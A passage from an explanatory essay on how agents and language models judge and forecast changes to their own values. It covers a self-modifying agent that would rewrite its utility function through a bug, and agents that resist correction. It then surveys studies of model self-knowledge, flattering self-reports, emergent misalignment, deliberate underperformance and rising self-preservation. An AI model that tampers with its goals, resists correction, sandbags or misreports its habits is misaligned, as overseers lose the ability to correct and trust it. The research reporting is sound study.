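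Aneri could also expect too much change. Pettigrew cites Bardi and colleagues for the claim that police training itself changes recruits' values, but their study found no significant change. If Aneri joins the police expecting a 10 and stays at 3, she loses two units. With equal weights, she should join only if she thinks the job has at least a 57 per cent chance of changing her as much as she expects.

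Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can favor learning to approve of oppression over resisting it, a problem Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose life under an oppressive government has a utility of 2 for a man now. It would have a utility of 3 if he became an activist and made the government a little milder, or 6 if he taught himself to approve of it. With equal weights, activism scores 3 and learning to approve scores (2 + 2 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

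Pettigrew therefore proposes giving more weight to selves whose values on the matter are closer to one's present values. He applies this to Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, however strongly he will object later, because his later self gets less weight the more extreme it becomes.

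Pettigrew's rule gives a later self less weight the further its values are from one's present values. This produces the answer he wants only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose signing has a value of 4 to Fernando now and −6 to his later self. He should sign if his later self gets less than 0.4 of the total weight. If the value to his later self is −36, that share has to be below 0.1. Pettigrew doesn't say how quickly weight should fall with distance, so the rule doesn't guarantee the answer he wants. Fernando's forecast of his later values also affects the result in two ways, because it determines both how bad signing will be for his later self and how much weight that self gets.

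The method also requires the utilities of different selves to be on the same scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can't be averaged together. The answer can also depend on how much detail a person uses to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When the parent considers an introverted Sophie and an extroverted Sophie separately, and allows for growing attached to whichever she seems to be, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or future self cares about. This requires knowing what one's later selves will care about.

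Pettigrew shows that people can choose badly when they decide, as many do, by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Suppose a café offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is lemon sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes people hate both, chocolate slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. People who choose the first menu will wish they had chocolate, and people who choose the second will be glad they don't have sorbet. The first menu is still better, because what matters is how much a person will like what she gets.

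### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A designed agent could face the nobleman's problem in a purer form, because it might be able to edit its goals directly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when such an agent would do so. Their agent has a utility function, which scores what happens, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total score, counting later scores for less.

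In their example, designers build an agent to win at chess by typing moves into a text interface. The agent discovers that a bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Whether it uses the command depends on which goals it judges the future by and whether it foresees how it will play afterwards.

Suppose the agent wins half its games, a win scores 1, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it keeps its goals, its expected total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. If it changes them, it will stop caring about chess after the current game, play at random and win one game in a hundred.

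| Agent | Goals used to judge the future | Play expected after the change | Value of leaving goals alone | Value of changing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new ones | As good as now | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present ones | As good as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present ones | Random | 5 | 0.59 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goals because it judges the result by the new goals, which are always satisfied. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would do so even if it correctly predicted its own play. The ignorant agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so it sees nothing to gain or lose from the command and might use it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that leave its actions optimal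 by its original goals, such as making its code run faster.

Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not modify its utility function, but he assumed that it would modify itself only for a strict improvement. Under that assumption, an ignorant agent would not modify itself either, because it thinks that modifying itself and leaving itself unchanged are equally good. Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption, so the ignorant agent might modify itself.

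Like the realistic agent, the nobleman judges the future by his present ideals and correctly predicts that his later self will not act on them. A person with the end-of-history illusion is closer to the ignorant agent, because he cares about his present values but assumes he will keep acting on them. If the forecast is accurate, giving all of Pettigrew's weight to the present self produces the realistic agent, and giving it all to the later self produces something close to the hedonistic one. Other weightings fall between the two.

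Being realistic is not always desirable in a machine. If its designers give it the wrong goals and try to correct them, it will resist, for the same reason that it refuses the chess command. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually will prefer to stop learning, to keep the goals it has. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* suggests using Pettigrew's theory to build agents that accept correction, by making them give some weight to the utilities they would have after the correction. Designers must choose this weight carefully, because with the figures above, the chess agent would use the bug if it gave its later self more than about 47 per cent of the weight.

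The proof also assumes that the agent knows how each modification will change it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. An agent that has to learn or guess the effects, as a language model would, could judge the future by its present goals and still lose them by accident, because it failed to predict how it would act after the modification.

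## What language models can say about their own behaviour

To forecast the effects of its own training, a language model would first need a reasonably accurate description of how it behaves now. Clara's forecast for security started from her present score, so an error in that score would have carried through to every later year. The same network produces a model's answers and its statements about them, which might give models an advantage over people in describing themselves, but experiments since 2024 support this only for fairly small predictions.

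### Predicting a single answer

The best-known positive result is from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. They then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training.

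A second model was trained on the first one's behaviour. If self-prediction only meant learning patterns from examples, the second model should have predicted that behaviour as well as the first model did.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct |

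Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so the result doesn't come from one of them being the better predictor. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the subtler objection that such a gap could reflect inherent differences between two models. A network may learn the patterns of a similarly built network more easily.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new practice in self-prediction. This also changed the model's answers to other prompts, and its predictions partly followed the change. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent.

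The models succeeded only with short answers. They could not predict the mood of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They could predict fairly well whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better (76.5 per cent correct) than Llama did (74.5 per cent). Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. This method would work for a single word but not for a page of text.

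*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. An AI investigator looked for such behaviour and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the code called them "a" and "b". Training models to predict whether such an edit would change their answer improved their predictions on new cases, including prompts from a different source. The researchers don't claim that the models do this by introspection, and each prediction still concerns one answer to one prompt.

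### Predicting a tendency

A value guides many choices, so describing it means saying how its holder tends to act across situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can do this for nine sets of behaviour, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, exploiting a flawed marking scheme and breaking an employer's rules. Their twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and two versions of each of three large models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

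In the pushback test, a model answered multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and the user then insisted on a different option each time. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. They also described the situation to the model and asked in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects, so a model can score well even if all its predictions are too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did by predicting that it would never give in.

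Averaged over all tests and models, the correlations were:

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The first column shows that models predict themselves better once they have seen the questions. The other two columns show why this does not amount to even a modest success. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself, and averaging what the other models said about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answer did.

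Those comparisons would prove little if all models behaved alike, because then there would be nothing particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour ÷ highest correlation that noise allows)²

If the other models' average correlates at 0.6 with a model's measured rates, and sampling noise would limit even a perfect forecaster to 0.9, the share of predictable variation specific to that model is 1 − (0.6 ÷ 0.9)², or about 0.56. The actual shares ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge questions, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for a test in which an airline's booking agent faces a customer who keeps demanding something the rules forbid. Self-report scored +0.01 on the airline test, even though nearly all the predictable variation was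 specific to the model. That test is also the hardest to predict, because a model that sees only the opening of a long conversation can't tell how it will go.

Another check was whether a model's answers matched its own behaviour better than that of other models. When models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. Giving a model its own measured record on other cases raised its score to +0.19, but a different model given the same record reached +0.28, so a model had no advantage in interpreting its own record.

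After the researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour that other models' behaviour already predicted, the answers models gave about themselves when they could see the questions still correlated at +0.12 with the remainder. Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of pushback. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or a sensible reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share.

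Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mainly a theory of AI assistants, learned from text about them and stated in the first person. Larger models did not do detectably better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their self-reports beat those of smaller models by 0.02, but the margin of error does not rule out an improvement of up to 0.17. The researchers wrote down most of their claims before scoring the final data and report the three that failed, which makes the negative result easier to trust. However, several of the large models never misbehaved in some tests, possibly because they detected that they were being tested, which left no variation in behaviour to correlate with their predictions.

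### The flattering tilt

Saying "you" in the question did make one reliable difference. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate 0.15 lower than the rate for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when they could see the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate higher than the general one, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

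Young adults who expect to improve show the same tilt when they forecast their own traits, though the models' tilt concerns how they behave now. That tilt is not always an error. On the marking-scheme test, models' reports about themselves were right on average to within 0.02, while the same models overestimated AI agents in general by 0.31. That test accounts for about a third of the average gap. Elsewhere the tilt mostly made self-reports less accurate. In a test of misuse under pressure, every model reported zero for itself, which was too low by 0.42 on average. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the final data, so it deserves less weight than the claims they fixed beforehand.

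Part of the cause may be that a question about "you" seems to ask for a policy. Models tended to state one ("I would not") when asked about themselves, but estimated a frequency when asked about others. When the researchers replaced "you" with "a capable AI agent" and changed nothing else, the share of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72 to 49 per cent among the small models. People may do something similar when asked how much they will change, describing their most likely future self and leaving out the less likely ones.

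On the marking-scheme test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's predictions about itself got worse when the prompt explained that the behaviour meant choosing the wrong answer for points, with the average falling from 0.75 to 0.00. The researchers also tried a survey technique for embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, but it drew out no admissions. Slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time usefully overcame the denial in only one model. These results don't show whether the models lack the information or withhold it.

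### Training that moves the target

If models don't learn to describe their own behaviour accurately by themselves, perhaps developers can teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and a harmless tendency to say yes. They measured how much more often each model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", and then fine-tuned the model to state its own rates. Afterwards, all four models predicted this tendency better on topics that the training had left out.

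But the training also changed the tendency. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30 per cent of the time, and its developers fine-tune it until it reliably answers "30". If that training also makes it firmer, so that it now gives in 20 per cent of the time, the answer it learned is wrong. The yes-saying gap shifted by 0.27 on average in Llama 3.3 70B and by only 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. The trained Llama model was partly describing its earlier behaviour, while Gemma gave a nearly accurate account after one round.

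The effects of training were also narrow. When the researchers repeated Binder and colleagues' training on single answers, Llama's accuracy on them rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its descriptions of its general tendencies barely moved, from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the next answer already exists inside the network while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to a report. On this account, a rate over hundreds of situations is not present in any single pass through the network, and training can at best make the model memorise it. If they are right, the positive result of 2024 and the negative one of 2026 are both correct, but only the second is about anything resembling a value.

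### Reporting a habit after training

Models are better at reporting their own behaviour when it is a single strong habit that they have just learned in training. This is the closest they come to human recall, although a fine-tuned model has no record of its former answers comparable to people's memories of what they used to be like.

In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without ever describing the behaviour, and the models could then describe it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports that one model they had trained to write unsafe programs stated, "The code I write is insecure". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three set-ups on openly available models. They trained one model to prefer gambles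 to smaller sure rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word such as "ring". They then asked questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All the answers about gambling fitted the trained habit, as did 82 per cent of those about code and about 70 per cent of those about the secret word.

This doesn't contradict *Strangers to Themselves*. A man who has taken up smoking may be able to say that he smokes but not on which days he smokes most. Betley and colleagues asked for the first kind of answer, and Blandfort and Pawar asked for the second.

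The first kind of report may also take very little to produce. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same reports by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. The numbers that made a model call itself a gambler did little to make it call its code insecure, so the researchers found no general ability to look inward. They suggest that models may adopt a separate persona for each subject.

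Models can also change in ways nobody intended, which is more worrying. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good or evil. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

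| Stage | Trivia: measured harm | Trivia: self-rating | Code: measured harm | Code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the bad examples | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After the repair | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, including the untouched ones, the rank correlation between harm and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can usefully supplement testing by asking a model about its own safety.

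The trivia columns give some reason for caution about models' ratings of their own harmfulness, because repair cut those ratings by more than three quarters but cut measured harm by only about two fifths. The largest model recovered almost completely. The two smaller ones still gave harmful replies while describing themselves as much improved, so a developer who relied on those descriptions would have stopped the repair too early.

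The self-ratings may also have a more mundane explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues had trained the trivia models to give wrong answers. A model that would otherwise call itself good will call itself evil once it has learned to answer questions wrongly, and good again once it has relearned to answer correctly, however it behaves in between. That would produce both the rise and the premature recovery. This explanation fits the code models less well, since their training contained no false answers to questions. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that the models learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything.

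Training a model on self-descriptions can change its behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misaligned and its self-descriptions inconsistent. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 only on those descriptions. The copy also became misaligned, at slightly higher rates than the first model, mostly in the actions it took as an agent. Descriptions from a model that had not been fine-tuned had no similar effect.

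### Adding a module that reports

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and attach a small trained add-on that makes it describe how it has been changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that a model already has some grasp of changes made to its own network, which such an add-on could put into words. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up this method in *Introspection Adapters*. They made several hundred copies of a model, gave each a known quirk, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest house, and trained a single add-on to make every copy describe its quirk. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

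Without the add-on, models of three sizes described their quirks correctly less than 10 per cent of the time. With it, the smallest was correct 37.7 per cent of the time and the largest 77.3 per cent, on quirks the add-on had not been trained on. The researchers then tested the add-on on 56 models that other people had trained to hide a bad habit and deny it. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the habit 59 per cent of the time with the add-on and 53 per cent with the next best tool. That lead is useful but modest, given how much training the add-on needs.

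Its reports also tend to miss the reason behind the habits. One model learned in training to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. It reported 2 of them unaided and 16 with the add-on, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from that system.

The more serious weakness is that the add-on often falsely reports a quirk from its training examples when applied to a model without one. On two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, 33 per cent of the add-on's responses reported such behaviour, against 15.8 per cent on models with other faults. If one model in twenty underperformed on purpose and those rates held, 1.65 per cent of all responses would be correct accusations and about 15 per cent would be false ones, so roughly nine accusations in ten would be wrong. An auditor would have to question each model many times and compare the rates.

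All these quirks were implanted on purpose. Value drift in ordinary use is mostly a side effect of training for something else. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of drift in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and shared online. Using 1,523 prompts, they measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 areas, such as weapons and fraud, and then asked the models how they had changed. The table shows how often the answers were correct (safer, riskier or unchanged) for models that were not used to train the add-ons.

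| Method | Qwen3, familiar areas | Qwen3, new areas | Gemma 3, familiar areas | Gemma 3, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model unaided | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| With the researchers' improved add-on | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

Without the add-on, the models did worse than chance every time because their answers leaned the wrong way or fitted none of the options. The add-on helped a great deal, but in new areas it gave Gemma almost no advantage over someone who never looked at the model. For familiar models in new areas, a small classifier that read the models' internal activity, without producing any self-description, did better on average than the add-on.

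## Language models predicting what training will do to them

An add-on that describes how training has changed a model comes too late to prevent the change. Two studies from autumn 2026 therefore asked language models to forecast how fine-tuning would change them. The forecasts were poor, partly because some effects of training are much harder to predict than others.

### What sets a model's values

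The effect of ordinary supervised fine-tuning is easier to predict, since a model largely takes on the leanings of its training text. Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to stay neutral on contested questions. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, supported the position under discussion.

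Training on WildChat made a small Llama model much more neutral about immigration. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions. Still, anyone who had counted the opinions in the data could have guessed the direction of both changes.

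The effects of preference optimisation are harder to predict. On standard datasets it usually had little effect, although in one case the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.27. The better and worse answers in those datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style, so they teach a model little about values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it.

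When the supportive answers were marked as better, the result depended on the training algorithm. The probability of a supportive answer about immigration rose by 0.53 under direct preference optimisation and by 0.15 under a variant called SimPO, but did not rise under proximal policy optimisation, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. A forecaster who had read every training example but didn't know the algorithm could have badly misjudged the size of the change.

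### Changes nobody trained for

Emergent misalignment is even harder to predict, because the new behaviour goes far beyond the training examples. Chen and colleagues made ten datasets of 1,000 examples, each showing one fault in one field, such as flattery in business advice or deliberately weak help with coding. They kept only examples that an AI safety monitor did not flag. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each dataset increased the intended fault most, but also increased others. Across their benchmark, a dataset that produced one fault usually produced many.

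Training for harmless traits can have harmful side effects too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including agreeableness, risk-taking and power-seeking. They trained three models to show more of each trait, usually with 50 example answers, and then measured all the other traits. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale on which 1 is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows some of the largest harmful effects, averaged over the three models.

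| Trait the training encouraged | Trait that also rose | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Liking for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Ethics based on good character | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

In hindsight, it is easy to see why a model that claims to be sentient might favor self-preservation, but few people would have guessed that training a model to cooperate makes it more punitive, since cooperative people tend to be agreeable. The researchers ran each combination only once, and an example answer that shows cooperation inevitably hints at other traits too, so some of these effects may come from the wording of the examples. But each effect appeared in all three models.

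A typical training run changed the other traits by about a quarter as much as the trait it targeted. A model that correctly predicted only the intended effect of its training would still have missed a good deal of change.

### Forecasting a fault before training

Chen and colleagues turned this problem into a test with more than 5,000 questions. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that training one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will produce one of 16 faults. To find the answer, the researchers trained the model and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions about the fault, 20 times each. In one of these, a user calls putting all their savings into high-risk investments a bold and smart move, and one of the four replies enthusiastically agrees. The fault counts as having emerged if the model chooses such replies clearly more often than it did before training.

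The test set contains 426 cases and uses the five most capable of the 17 models. The fault emerged in 95 cases, or 22 per cent. A forecaster could therefore be right 78 per cent of the time by always answering no, so the researchers also used AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the fault emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Suppose the forecasts were 60 and 20 per cent for two faults that emerged, and 40 and 10 per cent for two that did not. There are four ways to pair a fault that emerged with one that did not, and the one that emerged has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect forecasts give 1.

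| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained | 0.448 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Best of 17 leading models (Claude Opus 4.6), asked directly | 0.653 |
| How often the fault emerged in earlier training runs | 0.713 |
| Data-reading method combined with base rates | 0.801 |

The models' self-forecasts scored below chance, but probably not by a meaningful amount, so the result is best read as showing no skill. With 95 cases of one kind and 331 of the other, random guessing would typically produce an AUROC about 0.03 away from 0.5, and the typical gap is larger here because the cases are related.

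The researchers told each model how often it already showed the fault. The score may have fallen slightly below 0.5 because models reasoned that a fault they already showed was likely to get worse, whereas in this test set the present rate on its own had an AUROC of only 0.410. Since the models were given their present rates, poor knowledge of their present behaviour, which hampers models elsewhere, can't explain the failure here.

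Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that models are especially bad at predicting themselves. The models they trained were weaker than the outside forecasters, so the low score may reflect how hard the task is. The outside forecasters' results also suggest that the task is hard. On a set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent of the time. A fairer test would have the five models forecast one another as well as themselves. This experiment shows only that any private knowledge the models had was too slight to make up for their weakness as forecasters.

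In the best method, an AI auditor sampled 100 to 200 of the 1,000 training examples and wrote a short report on any bad habits in them. A second model used the report to score how consistently the data would push a model towards each fault. A simple statistical formula then combined these scores with how often each fault had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it.

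Most of that formula's success comes from the base rate and the reading of the data. The base rate alone beat every leading model that was asked directly, but it gives the same forecast for every dataset, so a developer needs the reading of the data to identify which dataset is dangerous. The formula uses almost no information about the particular model, much as Clara's forecast for security relied on data from other Dutch women of her generation and a single score of her own.

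Self-knowledge could still be useful, because the same dataset can affect different models differently. The researchers estimate that up to 40 per cent of the variation in whether faults emerged came from particular combinations of model and dataset, although that figure includes noise.

Three leading models also predicted the effects of training more accurately when the researchers showed them what the same data had done to weaker models. Their AUROCs rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, and most of the improvement came from the first example. Similarly, the women in the dating study predicted how much they would enjoy a date more accurately from one stranger's rating than from the man's profile.

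### Forecasting side effects

Hunter and colleagues instead asked three models to predict whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They put the question directly in some prompts. In others, they first had the model consider a theory that training selects among characters it has already learned to play, or showed it five training examples without naming the trait being trained. They averaged each model's answers and compared them with the actual effects of fine-tuning.

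They also tried several forecasts that did not depend on the model's own opinion. The table gives each forecast's rank correlation with the side effects of supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| The effect in reverse (training the second trait and measuring the first) | 0.18 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's estimate from correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
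| Training the same model on data aimed at no trait | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of the same model's other training runs | 0.58 |
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |

The models' own predictions were better than nothing. Claude's were slightly better, but the comparison is uneven because Claude could read the test questions and scoring instructions and the three models could not. Claude also did not tailor its forecasts to each model. The gap between 0.24 and 0.35 is therefore weak evidence about whether an outsider can forecast a model's changes better than the model can.

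The last row shows that the best predictor of a model's future was what had happened to other models that went through the same training, even though one of them was more than ten times its size. The drawback is that somebody has to train the other models first.

The researchers also instructed models to show a trait and measured their other traits. These measurements correlated with the effects of training at 0.58, more than twice the correlation for the models' stated predictions. The comparison covers only two of the three models, because the third cannot take such instructions. But it suggests that a model contains information about how its traits go together that it does not use when asked for a forecast.

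Predicting the average effect of a model's other training runs worked equally well, although that average ignores what the new training is for. Much of the change seems to happen regardless of the training's aim. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and it was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. On average, training it on other traits made it care less about the user (−0.99), claim more often to be sentient (+0.72) and refuse fewer harmful requests (a change of 0.56). Training on neutral data had smaller effects in the same directions.

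The drift moved the finished model towards the version from before post-training, which Alibaba has also released. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, and at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that post-training gave the model. If so, a good first forecast for Qwen3.5-9B, even without knowledge of the training data, would be that it will become a little more like its earlier version.

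### Forecasts read from inside a model

Researchers can also forecast the effects of training from a model's internal activity, without asking the model for a prediction. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the training examples through a model that had not yet been trained on them, averaged its internal activity and added that average back while the model answered test questions. The model then behaved somewhat as if it had been trained, and the method took a fraction of the time of training.

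They tried this on data that looks harmless but makes a model trained on it favour a particular animal, place or politician. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data could detect the problem. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
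| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction three times out of four, but it predicted only about a seventh of the rise for Reagan. Its prediction for New York was completely wrong. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the model's preference for New York, so the error may come from a general effect of training that the method doesn't imitate. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and picked the best result, which makes the forecasts look better than they would be in practice.

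Descriptions of values are a poor basis for forecasting what training on them will do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how far each model came to follow all 66. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the models' internal activity when they answered in line with each value and against it raised the correlation to 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this kind of method was about 0.89.

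One reason models forecast the side effects of their own training so badly may be that they reason from the names of traits. A model that does this will expect training for cooperation to make it kinder too, because people often write about the two together. But training acts on patterns inside the network, and those patterns only partly follow the meanings of the words.

Once some training has taken place, the forecast gets easier. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice in one field and measured how often they did so in others. For each pair of fields, nearly all the models fell close to a single line:

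z(rate in the new field) = a + b × z(rate in the training field)

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time will give unsafe advice in the new field about 31 per cent of the time, and a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time will do so in the new field about 54 per cent of the time. The line relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe advice on home repairs explained 97 per cent of the variation.

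Predictions were less accurate for a model that the researchers left out when fitting the line. These predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for flattery but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. The line also depends on which part of the network is trained. When the researchers changed only the last three layers, unsafe habits spread less to other fields than when they changed only the first three. Someone who knew only the training data would not foresee this difference.

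### Too little change, or the wrong change?

Models forecast their own changes badly, but that doesn't mean they are subject to the end-of-history illusion, because a model could predict plenty of change and still get the details wrong.

The main results of both studies can't show whether models have the end-of-history illusion, because AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the forecasts. If a model halved every probability it gave, its AUROC would be the same. To detect the illusion, researchers would have to compare how often models predicted no change with how often no change occurred.

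Neither paper compares how often models predicted no change with how often no change occurred. Chen and colleagues report that the fault did not emerge in 331 of 426 cases, but not how often the models expected this. Their outcome measure also doesn't distinguish a fault that became rarer from one that stayed the same. Hunter and colleagues offered "no change" as an answer and counted an averaged prediction as "no change" if it was close enough to zero, but they report neither how often models predicted it nor how often it happened. They report that the models got the direction right 60 per cent of the time and Claude 64 per cent, but without those counts it is hard to know how much better than guessing that is.

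The appendices offer limited evidence about outside forecasters. Chen and colleagues collected up to 20 forecasts for each of their training cases from an open model called Inkling. Inkling gave a fault more than a 50 per cent chance at least once in only 34 per cent of the cases where the fault emerged. It gave a forecast below 50 per cent in 87 per cent of the cases where the fault did not emerge. The researchers conclude that Inkling underestimates how often faults emerge.

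Ellenberg's objection applies here too. Faults emerged in about 26 per cent of these cases, so a forecaster who knew only that rate would correctly give each case a 26 per cent chance and never go above 50. It would seem to be denying change when it was only unsure which cases would change. Inkling's average forecast would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't give it.

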